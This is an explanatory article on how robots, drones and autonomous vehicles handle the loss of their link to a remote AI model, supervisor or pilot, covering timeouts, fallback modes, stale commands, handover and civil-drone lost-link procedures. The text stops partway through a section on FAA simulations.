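# What an embodied AI agent should do when cut off from its remote model or supervisor

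## What can a robot lose when its link fails?

In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats bobbing off the coast of California during a test. Operations stopped for almost an hour, according to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report published by Marine Link.

Many robots, drones and driverless vehicles depend on a remote AI model or person. Some send camera images to a large AI model in a data centre, which sends back movements to carry out. Others drive or fly themselves while a person in an office monitors them, and others have a pilot who steers them by radio. The link is the data connection between the machine and whatever directs or supervises it, and every such machine needs some behaviour for when the link fails. The choice of behaviour may hardly matter for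 an empty boat in open water, where an hour's drift is mostly a nuisance, but the problem is harder for a drone with twenty minutes of battery left or a car on a level crossing.

Designers accept this dependence partly because a robot's own computer can handle small jobs but often cannot process large amounts of sensor data in real time, as Tahir and Parasuraman explain in *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025). Engineers therefore send the heavy work to cloud servers and accept the delay. Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, defended the Navy's use of Starlink because it is cheap, available to anyone and works nearly everywhere. He thinks these benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems sensible, provided the machine behaves acceptably during an outage.

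### The model, the supervisor and the driver

What counts as tolerable depends on what sat at the far end.

When a robot is cut off from a remote model, an AI model that runs off the machine and supplies its perception, plans or actions, it can lose the abilities that depend on that model. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes Moxie, a 15-inch companion robot for children that needed a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud to hold conversations. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, ran out of money. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop functioning, probably within days. Even if its motors and microphone still worked, the robot would lose its ability to converse, and waiting would not restore it.

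A robot that loses its link can use only what runs on board. That might be a smaller model. Google has one for robots that needs no network and, according to Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model*, does almost as well as the version that relies on the cloud. Or it might be only the controllers that keep the joints steady. Either way, the designer has to work out what the robot can still do competently.

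Losing a remote supervisor is different, because the machine remains as capable as before. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves and contact a remote team when the software cannot decide how to proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker sends advice but does not take control. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls such a person a remote assistant. Under the definition in its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the assistant can give the vehicle information or advice to help it continue the trip, and can also alert the driving system that it needs to end the trip and reach a safe state.

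If a car's supervisor was there to help, losing the link only makes the car less useful, and it can keep doing anything it never needed help with. If the supervisor was there to catch mistakes, every further minute of driving carries a risk that it did not carry before, however well the car drives. Most supervisors do some of both, so the designer has to decide both what the machine may do without permission and how long it may continue with nobody able to stop it. Driving along an empty street is probably acceptable by both tests, but driving around a police cordon is not.

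A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, so when the link fails, nobody is driving. The car may still be following the last command, such as a third of full throttle with the wheels turned slightly left. At 50 km/h it covers nearly 14 metres every second, so the on-board system has to take over almost immediately. That system may be very simple, because a human was meant to do the driving.

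A robot can depend on all of these remotely and lose only one. The July 2026 survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats partial failure as more common than total failure, so it recommends specifying how the loss of each dependency should limit what the robot may do. Losing a cloud service or holding an out-of-date authorisation should revoke the capabilities that relied on it. Balance, braking and load support should stay available because they should already be running locally. This is a good rule, but applying it requires knowing which capabilities rely on each dependency, which is much harder to establish when a single neural network turns images and instructions directly into movement than when a robot is built from separate modules.

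### How links fail

The simplest failure is total silence, which can happen even when the radio works. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of that year's large outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling trouble. If a robot's server overheats, the robot may still have a working connection but get no response.

Delay is harder to handle because the link still works, but too slowly. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, timed a mobile robot that used a remote model over a network. One round took 139 milliseconds, including 97 for the model and 21 for the network. When the company added an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds, the total rose to more than a third of a second. Many tasks can tolerate that, but it is too slow for catching a slipping glass.

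The average delay does not settle the matter either. The Next Web gives a rule for deciding whether a control loop (the cycle of sensing, computing and moving) can run over a given path:

L_path + k·σ_jitter ≤ L_budget

Here L_path is the typical delay, σ_jitter is how much the delay varies, k is the safety margin the designer picks, and L_budget is the longest delay the task can tolerate. Suppose a task can tolerate 200 milliseconds, the path usually takes 120, and the delay varies by 30. If the designer sets k to 3, the sum is 210 milliseconds, which exceeds the budget, so the loop should not run over that path.

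Staleness is the age of the newest remote instruction or prediction when the machine uses it. It can be high even on a fast link. A server may take only 20 milliseconds to deliver an instruction based on a two-second-old picture, but a robot moving at one metre per second is by then two metres from where the picture showed it. A correct command can be dangerous if it arrives too late, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends explicit limits on the age of data and the lifetime of commands.

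A link can also fail in only one direction. If commands still reach the robot but its video no longer reaches the operator, the operator steers without seeing, while the robot's receiver registers a healthy connection. If only the video gets through, the operator can watch but not control the robot.

People also break links on purpose. An adversary can jam a link by drowning its signal in radio noise, and can choose when and where to do it. The adversary can therefore trigger whatever the machine does when cut off. If a drone always lands where it loses its link, someone with a jammer can choose where it lands.

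The company or government that provides a link can also restrict it, and the resulting failure may not look like an ordinary fault. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units began to lose contact with drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, but only when the drones exceeded certain speeds. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the drone and unit. A stationary terminal might well have passed every check. Responsibility remains disputed. Militarnyi reports that SpaceX acted at the White House's request, while Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) records an anonymous White House denial and a statement by Elon Musk that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide any speed limits. Slowing down might have restored the link, but that helps only if a designer planned for it beforehand.

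Finally, the link can work while nobody is free to answer. A remote team large enough for normal demand may be far too small when every vehicle in a city needs advice in the same ten minutes. The network can also be overloaded. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry the data when several boats and flying drones were in use together, and the safety report that Reuters reviewed gave the cause as "multiple-vehicle load". Both problems get worse as the fleet grows, so a trial with one robot probably won't reveal them.

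### What the machine can do about it

The basic responses are few, and each is right for some machine and dangerous for another.

- Continue. An automatic pet feeder has no good reason to stop when its server does. In August 2026 a communication fault left some feeders offline and pets without their scheduled meals, as TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) reported; a timetable stored in the feeder would have been enough. For a car with a remote driver, on the other hand, continuing means following the last steering command into whatever is there.
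- Hold position. This suits a camera drone hovering over a field during a dropout of a few seconds. With the battery nearly flat, the same hover ends in a fall.
- Return to the starting point. A survey drone that has just flown over open country can usually go back the way it came. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge may hit the deck if its return routine begins with a climb.
- Stop or land nearby. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can pull over to the side and wait. A drone above a motorway should not come down where it happens to be.
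- End the operation deliberately, for instance by cutting the engines of an aircraft. Over a closed test range at sea, that can be the best way to keep a stray drone from reaching a shipping lane. Over a crowd it would be about the worst thing to do.

The kind of failure further narrows the robot's options. The table gives a plausible first move for each kind, but the task and the place may require a different one.

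| Failure | Reasonable first response | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Total silence | Start the response stored for this task and place | Repeating the last command |
| Delay | Slow down until the delay fits the task | Full speed on late commands |
| Stale data | Discard instructions past their age limit | Obeying a message because it is the newest |
| One direction only | Treat as lost whatever needs a reply; keep sending position | Assuming that somebody can see |
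| Jamming or restriction | Use on-board navigation; leave the affected area or speed range | One fixed response that an attacker can trigger |
| Link works, nobody free | Go on with what needs no permission, or wait out of the way | Waiting in a traffic lane |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* holds that no response is universally safe. Stopping is its main example, because a balancing robot may fall over and a robot holding a load may drop it. Stopping is still often correct for an industrial arm bolted to the floor. It is also simple, engineers can test it, and it needs hardly any perception.

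A robot that is stable when stopped can still be in the way, as were the robotaxis that halted in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and later in Wuhan. Other drivers can get around a single stopped car, but one network failure can stop a whole fleet at once, and getting the cars moving again may require the link that failed. Stopping is a good default if the machine is stable at rest and does no harm where it stops, and a designer has to establish both before relying on it.

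### Fallback, degraded mode and minimal risk condition

Engineers have names for the parts of a planned response, and people mix them up constantly.

A fallback is the behaviour a machine switches to when normal operation is no longer justified. All the responses listed above can serve as fallbacks. "Continue" is a fallback if the machine follows a stored plan instead of live instructions.

In degraded mode, a robot continues to operate with a smaller, stated set of permitted actions. A warehouse robot that has lost its remote model might keep carrying boxes along known routes at half speed but refuse to pick up anything unfamiliar. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists slower movement, a smaller workspace and the loss of particular skills as typical restrictions. A robot that simply performs worse without its remote model, without stated limits on its actions, is not in degraded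 mode. The mode should not end automatically when the signal returns, because somebody may have moved the boxes in the meantime. The survey recommends restoring the conditions that the task requires and obtaining authorisation before normal work resumes.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, such as parked off the road. A fallback is the response that may bring the vehicle to that state. California's DMV defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Read literally, this definition concerns only crashes, so it does not obviously cover an ambulance stuck behind the car, and it does not specify where the car must stop. Under the DMV's definitions, a fallback follows a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, or a departure from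 the conditions it was designed for. A car that has lost only its remote assistant may still drive perfectly well, so it is unclear from the definitions alone whether it has to fall back.

The same gap turned up in the drafting of international rules. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) gave notice of a regulation on automated driving, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Its drafters used a close variant of the term, "mitigated risk condition". In April 2026 SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, pointed out in a comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers had to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. Under that item, a manufacturer would not have had to report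 a robotaxi that reached the condition while blocking the exit of a fire station.

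## How does a machine know it is cut off, and how long should it wait?

A robot can detect a broken link only indirectly, by measuring how long ago the last message arrived and comparing that with a limit.

The messages it times are usually heartbeats, short messages that the other end sends at fixed intervals to show that the link works. If the time since the last heartbeat, measured on the receiver's own clock, reaches a set limit called the timeout, the receiver treats the link as lost. MAVLink is a messaging standard for drones, and its *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* gives typical values for a radio link of one heartbeat a second and disconnection after four or five missed ones. *Constellation* (2026) describes a control system for laboratory experiments in which each sender announces its interval in advance. The sender also transmits an extra heartbeat whenever its state changes, so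 it can report a fault without waiting for the next scheduled heartbeat.

The receiver waits for several misses because radios often drop messages. Suppose a radio loses one message in twenty at random and the sender transmits one heartbeat a second. A receiver that declared the link lost after two misses in a row would raise about nine false alarms an hour, while one that waited for five would raise one in roughly 900 hours. Real radios lose messages in bursts, such as when a lorry parks in front of the antenna, so false alarms after five misses would be much more frequent than this estimate.

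### What silence cannot show

A robot that gets no reply cannot tell why from the silence alone. If it sent a camera image to its server, the network may have dropped the image, the server may have crashed, or the reply may be late. If it asked a person for permission, the person may be on another call.

More careful engineering cannot fully remove this ambiguity. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied networks with no upper limit on delay, where no timeout can distinguish with certainty between a crashed program and a very slow one. They judged failure detectors by completeness (eventually suspecting every crashed program) and accuracy (limiting false suspicions of healthy ones). A shorter timeout detects real crashes sooner but wrongly suspects healthy programs more often.

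A robot can still roughly locate the fault by trying several contacts in order and noting the first that doesn't answer. It might try its own router, then the server's status page, then the model, and finally ask the human to press a button. But it should not wait for a diagnosis before responding to the lost connection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against continuing high-risk actions unchanged just because the cause is uncertain.

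Heartbeats can also continue when the program or person behind them has stopped responding. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a software library for communicating with drones. The library keeps sending heartbeats even when the program using it has frozen, so the drone still registers a healthy link. An optional deadman timer allows heartbeats only while the program keeps calling a particular function. The call has to come from the part of the program that does the real work, since a separate timer would keep calling the function during a freeze. Similarly, a supervisor's computer can send heartbeats while the supervisor is asleep, so only an action by the supervisor, such as answering a prompt, is evidence that anyone is watching.

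### Checking the age of a message

A machine also can't tell from an on-time heartbeat how old the other data on the link is. Resending lost messages can make the data staler, because more messages get through but they are older when they arrive.

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets out a way to check for it. The system stamps each observation with the time at which the sensor took it, and keeps that stamp with any instruction that the model derives from it. Before moving, the robot checks that

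t − t_s + ε ≤ A

Here t is the time of the movement, t_s is the timestamp, ε is the maximum disagreement between the two clocks, and A is the maximum age the task allows. For example, if an image is 85 milliseconds old and the clocks may disagree by up to 20 milliseconds, the sum is 105 milliseconds. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, the robot discards the instruction.

The robot has to repeat the check for every movement, because an instruction that is fresh when it arrives can expire before the robot finishes carrying it out. This matters for action chunks, the short sequences of movements that many robot models output at once.

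If the clocks are unreliable, the robot can send the server a fresh random number and time the answer on its own clock. A correct answer within 300 milliseconds means that the server was working at some point during that time and that the link carried messages both ways. An ordinary heartbeat tests only one direction.

### Too short or too long

A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) with a 2-second timeout covers 26.8 metres between the last message and its first reaction. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about another 15 metres, so the car stops about 42 metres from where it received the last message. A 2-second timeout is far too long for a car with a remote driver, but it may be needlessly short for a car that can drive itself and has lost only its supervisor.

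Cutting the timeout to half a second reduces the 26.8 metres to 6.7. But the car then brakes for every half-second gap in mobile coverage, and eventually another vehicle will hit it from behind.

Manufacturers' timeouts vary widely, partly because their machines depend on the link for different things. Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters* lists half a second for the loss of manual control, in a setting the company has since replaced. The timeout is this short because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timeout triggers. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds for a lost telemetry link. Spacecraft use the same kind of countdown but wait much longer, often days.

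Lengthening the timeout can reduce false alarms, but a robot would need a firm upper limit based on its speed and surroundings. In an ArduPilot forum thread, *Failsafe Changes*, contributors discussed a radio that seemed to trigger a 5-second timeout although data was still arriving. One accepted that the limit could be a little longer but objected that repeated extensions would defeat its purpose. Chandra and Toueg describe software that lengthens its timeout automatically after each false alarm. That is reasonable in a data centre, but on a robot with no upper limit, a bad radio or repeated jamming could extend the timeout until it no longer protected anyone.

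A better approach is to set separate delays for the first reaction and the more disruptive one that follows. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a short timeout for loss of manual control, after which the drone by default holds its position for a further delay before flying home or landing. Operators can lengthen that second delay for long flights with patchy reception. The drone therefore stops obeying an old command quickly, but a brief dropout does not end the flight. Chandra and Toueg set a similar standard for software, in which wrongly suspecting a failure may stall the program but must never make it produce a wrong result. A false alarm should likewise delay a robot's work without injuring anyone.

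### Waiting as a ski rental problem

Once the robot is holding, it has to decide when to give up on the link. Computer scientists study this kind of choice as the ski rental problem. Every morning, a skier who does not know how many days she will ski has to choose between renting skis at a price of 1 per day and buying them for a fixed price.

The robot's choice between waiting and falling back is like the choice between renting and buying. Suppose each second of waiting adds 1 unit of risk, while falling back carries a one-time penalty of 30 units for the blocked pavement, the abandoned delivery and the person who has to fetch the machine. If the robot knew how long the outage would last, it would wait out anything shorter than 30 seconds and fall back immediately for anything longer, but it has to choose without knowing.

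| Fall back after | Cost if the link returns at 5 s | Cost if it returns at 11 s | Cost if it returns at 10 min | Worst case, relative to hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 | 30 | 30 | no limit |
| 10 s | 5 | 40 | 40 | 4 times |
| 30 s | 5 | 11 | 60 | 2 times |
| 60 s | 5 | 11 | 90 | 3 times |
| Best in hindsight | 5 | 11 | 30 | – |

If the robot is set to wait up to 30 seconds and the link returns sooner, waiting was the best possible choice. If the link stays down, the robot loses 30 seconds to waiting and the equivalent of another 30 to fallback, twice the loss from falling back immediately. For a wait of T seconds, the worst-case ratio of the robot's loss to the smallest possible loss is 1 + 30/T when T is below 30 and 1 + T/30 when T is above it. The ratio is 2 at T = 30 and higher for every other T, so no other fixed wait has a better guarantee.

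A random wait can do better on average than a fixed one. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives the classic figure of about 1.58 times the best cost in hindsight. A random wait could help against an attacker who times the jamming, but it also makes the machine harder to test and harder for bystanders to understand.

Records of past outages are probably more useful than choosing the wait at random. Suppose that 80% of dropouts last 5 seconds and the rest last ten minutes. Any outage that passes 5 seconds will then last ten minutes, so a robot that falls back just after 5 seconds loses 11 units on average, against 16 under the 30-second rule. But the records may be a poor guide, for instance if the robot has moved to a new city. Kim and Fan therefore confine the wait to a range around the break-even point. With a range of 15 to 60 seconds, the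 robot would wait 15 seconds and lose 13 units on average. Even with useless records, it would never lose more than about three times the smallest possible loss.

All of this assumes a steady risk, but many risks grow. If the risk rate rises by 1 unit per second every second, the total reaches 30 after 7.7 seconds. The rule still works if the designer counts accumulated risk instead of seconds. It fails when the consequences of fallback change during the wait, as they do for a drone whose battery will soon be too low to fly home. It also assumes that fallback ends the risk, although a drone flying home unsupervised can still hit something.

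The more basic problem is that a rule guaranteed to do at most twice as badly as the best choice in hindsight can still be unsafe, because even that best choice may carry an unacceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian. The designer should first work out how long the machine can wait and still reach a safe state, and use the ski-rental rule only within that limit.

### A delivery drone and a telescope

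*Uncrew C2 Loss*, a page by Lamprecht from an archived draft manual for DroneUp's delivery drones, gives much more specific times. On the ground, a control station that has not responded for more than 6 seconds is a sign that the link is lost. The drone waits 45 seconds for its server and continues what it was doing in the meantime. By the ski-rental rule, that wait would suit a fallback that is as bad as 45 seconds of unsupervised flight.

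If the winch that lowers the parcel is locked, the drone then returns home. If it is not, the drone allows another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, and at 75 seconds commands the winch to retract. If the winch still has not locked at 105 seconds, the drone commands it to let out the line and heads home. A single timeout would have worked badly here, because a drone that leaves halfway through a delivery may drag a line behind it. The draft sets a separate 5-second timeout for the connection between the flight controller and the on-board computer, which makes sense because the winch logic runs on that computer and cannot help if the flight controller has lost contact with it.

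Lamprecht's *Link Loss (LTE)*, the companion page on mobile-network failures, lists the possible causes as a weak signal, broken hardware and a failed server. The pilot gets the same "C2 Lost" announcement for each.

A telescope can afford to be more relaxed. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a solar telescope in eastern China that language-model agents help to run, with four levels of operation:

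- Level 0 uses the remote model.
- Level 1 reduces the agents that assess clouds, flares and image quality to plain data summaries, and leaves decisions to a smaller model on site. The team had not yet benchmarked that model for lack of hardware.
- Level 2 hands control to the older rule-based scheduler, which had already run for two and a half years.
- Level 3 is a human observer.

A monitor keeps testing the remote model. After three consecutive failed calls, each with a 5-second timeout, the system drops to Level 1. The switch takes less than 60 seconds. One successful call restores Level 0. The slow switch is harmless here because a late decision mostly means losing some observations, and separate safety checks examine every command, whichever level produced it.

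### Flapping

Because the telescope's system recovers so quickly, a poor connection can make it switch back and forth between levels, which engineers call flapping. If half of all calls failed at random, it would drop to Level 1 after 14 calls on average and return to Level 0 after about two more. If recovery required ten successes in a row, the system would stay at Level 1 for roughly 2,000 calls, which is probably the right level for such a poor connection.

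Flapping is a nuisance for a telescope but dangerous for a car, which may alternate between pulling over and rejoining traffic. A flapping link can also defeat the ski-rental rule. If the link repeatedly fails for 29 seconds and then works for one, a robot that restarts its 30-second countdown each time never falls back. In ten minutes it accumulates 580 units of risk, whereas stopping at the start would have added only 30. The countdown should therefore depend on total silence over the last few minutes, or restart only after the link has worked for a while.

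A single successful message is weak evidence that the connection has recovered. The message may have sat in a queue during the outage, or the robot may have passed through a small patch of coverage. *Physical AI* recommends hysteresis (a stricter condition for returning to a mode than for leaving it) and a minimum time in each mode. For example, a robot might enter a restricted mode after five missed heartbeats but leave it only after 30 seconds of nearly complete reception. This keeps the robot in the restricted mode somewhat longer, which is usually a minor drawback if that mode is safe.

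Some fallbacks should run to the end even if the fault that triggered them clears. When PX4 detects a satellite-navigation fault, the drone can resume its mission if the fault clears while it is still holding. Once it has started to return or land, it continues doing so.

### Who is in charge when the link returns

Under ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a copter stays in its fallback mode after contact returns until the pilot selects another mode. The DroneUp draft is less strict and lets a mission in progress resume if the server comes back within the 45-second wait. After a mobile-network failure, the pilot presses Pause on reconnection to confirm control of the aircraft, then orders it home. Pausing first is sensible because fresh position data on the pilot's screen shows only that the drone can send data, not that it can receive commands.

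Old commands are another danger because they can pile up in the network during an outage and then arrive together, including some from a server that has since been replaced. *Physical AI* deals with this through leases. A lease gives the supervisor permission to command the robot, and it expires at a set time on the robot's own clock unless the supervisor renews it. The supervisor may renew it only after completing a real check of the task, so a frozen supervisor loses control even if it keeps sending heartbeats.

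A lease alone does not guarantee that only one controller is in charge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, for software workers, that an instruction sent before the lease expires can arrive afterwards. The remedy is to number each grant of authority and reject any instruction that carries an older number. A robot has to make that check on board, because the outage may have made the server's record of who is in charge wrong. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes such a system for 96 robots. If a robot's control program crashes while the cloud is computing the robot's next action, the replacement program connects under a new number and discards the action meant for its predecessor.

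The returning supervisor also has to find out what happened in the meantime. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that puts a vial in a rack just before the connection drops. The supervisor never receives confirmation. It should check the rack before repeating the order, because otherwise the robot may reach for an empty holder or move a second vial. In *HearthNet* (2026), where several AI agents run a smart home, the coordinating agent enforces a similar check. If a returning agent relies on an outdated record of the house or an expired lease, it has to update its information and request permission again.

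Until that is done, the on-board controller should keep authority. It should also choose a safe moment for the handover, and not hand over while, for example, a vehicle is halfway across a lane on its way to the hard shoulder. Whether a person must approve the handover depends on what the robot lost. A warehouse robot that has recovered its remote model can probably resume automatically after these checks, but if it stopped because nobody was supervising it, a supervisor should first confirm that they are back.

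## What do civil drones do when the control link is lost?

A drone's pilot needs a two-way command-and-control (C2) link. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink returns its position and the state of its systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, counts the failure of either as a lost link in *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers.

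When a civil drone loses its control link, it follows a preprogrammed procedure. A small drone's procedure mostly has to suit its operator and the people below. A large drone in controlled airspace also has to fit in with airliner traffic, even though air traffic controllers can no longer give it instructions.

### How a small drone returns home

In the typical sequence Skydio describes for its drones, the pilot gets a visual alert at the ground station, and the drone tries to reconnect during a countdown whose length the operator has set. During the countdown, the drone continues any automated routine it was flying, or stops and hovers if the pilot was flying by hand. If the countdown ends without a connection, the drone carries out the return that the operator configured before the flight, then lands automatically.

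Many small drones return by climbing to a preset height, flying straight to the home point (normally the take-off spot) and descending. This is a reasonable default because the take-off spot was clear at least once and the operator is probably still near it. But each step can go wrong, and nobody can correct the drone during the return.

### When returning home is dangerous

The straight flight is safe only if the return height clears everything on the way. A drone set to return at 40 metres can hit a 60-metre crane that it flew around on the way out. Setting the height well above the local obstacles helps, but it takes the drone closer to crewed aircraft, and the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones cap them at 400 feet (about 120 metres). Indoors, the drone can hit the ceiling as it climbs to its return height. Obstacle sensors reduce the risk, though they often miss thin wires.

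Wind is harder to plan for because it changes during the flight. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has a 10 m/s wind behind it. It covers 3 kilometres in two minutes. Coming back against the same wind, it moves over the ground at only 5 m/s and needs ten minutes. The longest it can afford to wait before setting off is

T_wait = E − R − V − d/(v − w)

where E is the flight time left in the battery, R is a reserve, V is the time for the climb and landing, d is the distance home, v is the drone's airspeed and w is the headwind. With 14 minutes of battery, a 1-minute reserve and 2 minutes for the climb and landing, the drone can wait for 1 minute. In still air it could wait for more than seven. If the headwind is 12 m/s instead of 10, the flight home takes nearly 17 minutes and the drone cannot make it at all. Wind is usually stronger higher up, so the climb at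 the start of the return may be enough to cause this. A drone should therefore repeat the calculation as it flies, and pick a nearer landing place while it still has the battery to reach one.

The place the drone should return to may also have moved. If a boat travels at 5 m/s for ten minutes after launching a drone, the drone's stored home point is 3 kilometres behind the boat, in open water. Some drones can update the home point from the position of the pilot's controller, but the updates stop when the link fails. If the drone then takes two minutes to fly back, it arrives 600 metres behind the boat.

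A clear take-off spot can fill with people. A camera operator who launches beside a marathon's finish line at dawn may have an empty road, but by noon the same spot is too crowded for a safe landing. Even if the home point is fenced off, the straight route back to it can cross the crowd. An operator can avoid both problems by choosing a landing place away from the event and a route around it, but has to do so before the flight.

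Returning home also depends on satellite navigation, and interference that blocks the control link may block that too. A drone that has lost both can't reliably find its home point, so it needs another fallback, such as a slow descent where it is. *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency* (Jung and Nag, 2020) describes nine requirements for handling both kinds of failure. The FAA, industry and universities developed these requirements, and NASA's partners practised them in flight. If a network failure cuts off a whole fleet, every drone may head for the same depot at the same height, so operators with several drones should give them different return heights or landing places.

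### From first silence to landing in controlled airspace

Large uncrewed aircraft have more time and more people to coordinate with. The Civil Air Navigation Services Organisation (CANSO), which represents air traffic control providers, sets out a typical procedure in *ANSP Considerations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2011), a guide that it has since updated:

1. The aircraft waits long enough to rule out a brief dropout. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it on radar, then switches to code 7400, which means lost link.
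2. The remote pilot, whose own software should have raised the alarm, contacts air traffic control, probably by landline.
3. The aircraft keeps its assigned altitude and heading for the time being.
4. After another agreed interval it may circle in a known place while the crew tries to reconnect.
5. It flies to an alternate airport, back to base or onward along its planned route. Most aircraft so far have gone back to base.
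6. It may circle again on the way, in places that controllers know about.
7. It lands or, in rare cases, flies into the ground at a chosen point where nobody lives.

The telephone call matters because some aircraft relay the pilot's conversation with controllers, so one fault can cut off both control and voice. If the control link returns partway through the procedure, CANSO expects the pilot to request an amended clearance. By then the controller has moved other aircraft away from the lost-link route, and a pilot who turned without a new clearance could fly into one of them.

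Under the FAA notice, a controller who sees code 7400 looks up the procedure for that flight, coordinates with others so the aircraft can carry it out, and tells a manager so there is a record. If the aircraft departs from its stored procedure, the controller follows the emergency rules.

The notice also sets minimum contents for a US lost-link procedure:

- the route that the aircraft will fly
- the points where it will circle, which it calls orbit points
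- the altitudes, which allow controllers to send other traffic above or below
- the communications procedures, such as whom the pilot should call
- planned termination points, in case recovery is not feasible

The stored procedure needs to include the termination points because a pilot without an uplink may be unable to end the flight. The notice is inconsistent about when to use them. Its list reserves termination for an aircraft that nobody can feasibly recover, but its definition of a lost-link procedure requires termination whenever the link cannot be established. If operators followed the definition literally, a working aircraft would crash in a field when it could have landed on a runway. CANSO treats termination as a last resort, which makes more sense.

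The FAA's notice *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) expired in April 2017, but only because the agency moved the contents into its standing order for controllers, according to the FAA's record of the notice.

### Why controllers want a predictable aircraft

An air traffic controller normally keeps aircraft apart by telling them where to go. When a drone loses its control link, the controller can only redirect the other aircraft, and so needs to know where the drone will go and when it will turn. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger et al., 2019) reports that controllers in earlier FAA research were more concerned about knowing the lost-link procedure than about which procedure it was.

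The aircraft should therefore usually fly its stored route, even if an on-board planner could probably find a shorter way home or a quieter airport. The stored route is usually safer because other people know it. If the controller has cleared traffic from that route, a shorter one may still be full of aircraft. The aircraft should deviate to avoid an immediate collision, but even then it helps if other pilots can predict which way it will move.

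Manufacturers and operators have each chosen their own lost-link procedures, a problem that both CANSO and George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) describe. If two similar aircraft lose their links over the same town, one might turn back after two minutes while the other flies on to an alternate airport 50 kilometres ahead. Both procedures may be safe, but the controller has to keep both paths clear until they find out which procedure each aircraft is following. The warning code has also varied. When the FAA introduced 7400 for lost links, the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, still sent 7600, the code for a failed voice radio.

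In the United States, the details of lost-link procedures were in each operator's Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, the document that permits the flight. Thompson and colleagues note that these certificates have no standard format and that the FAA never intended them for briefing controllers. A controller handling heavy traffic may struggle to find the right page.

CANSO offers its seven-stage sequence as a starting point for each operator to negotiate with the local air traffic provider, and considers it critical that they agree on the intervals between stages. It also wants operators to plot their lost-link routes, diversion airports and termination points on aeronautical charts. These arrangements would help a controller who handles a few familiar operators, but would work less well for aircraft that cross many providers' airspace, because each provider could negotiate different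 intervals.

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, has gone further with DO-400, which sets out common procedures for every stage of a flight from taxiing to the end of the landing roll. It aims to make a lost control link as routine as a lost voice radio, for which crewed aircraft already have standard procedures, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. Martin Koschel of Reliable Robotics, who helped to write the document, says controllers and other pilots could trust what an aircraft will do without knowing its type or operator. His company builds uncrewed aircraft and would benefit from fewer case-by-case waivers, but he is probably right. DO-400 is guidance and becomes official only if the FAA adopts it.

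### Comparing procedures before anyone flies them

A standard procedure could still be a bad one, so the people writing it need a way to compare candidates. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012) worked on this problem in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a graduate project at George Mason University for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE wanted measures of how well a proposed procedure would work for controllers, and a method that people could run quickly, even if it was less realistic. A rough method of this kind can quickly rule out poor candidates, but it is less likely to reveal whether a busy controller will overlook a message on the screen, which turned out to matter.

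In *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, NASA researchers Thipphavong, Lauderdale and Idris used more realistic traffic. They simulated large uncrewed aircraft flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas along nine routes. Four were normal routes, four followed current lost-link procedures, and one was a more conservative route through less busy airspace. They ran eleven flights on each route, ten minutes apart, among recorded tracks of real traffic. The spacing is useful because a route that is clear at 10:00 may be crowded at 10:20. Because recorded aircraft cannot move out of the way, this kind of test can measure how much work a procedure would leave for controllers but not how well they would cope with it.

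### What happened near the airport

The FAA studied lost links in two simulations with working controllers. For the simulation near an airport, Thompson and colleagues recruited ten controllers who had never worked with uncrewed aircraft. They worked in pairs, one handling arrivals at Oakland in California and the other departures. Each pair completed twelve half-hour scenarios with a lost link and three without. The pilots could still talk to the controllers by radio, and the researchers had added the lost-link routes to the kind of charts controllers already use for arrivals and departures.

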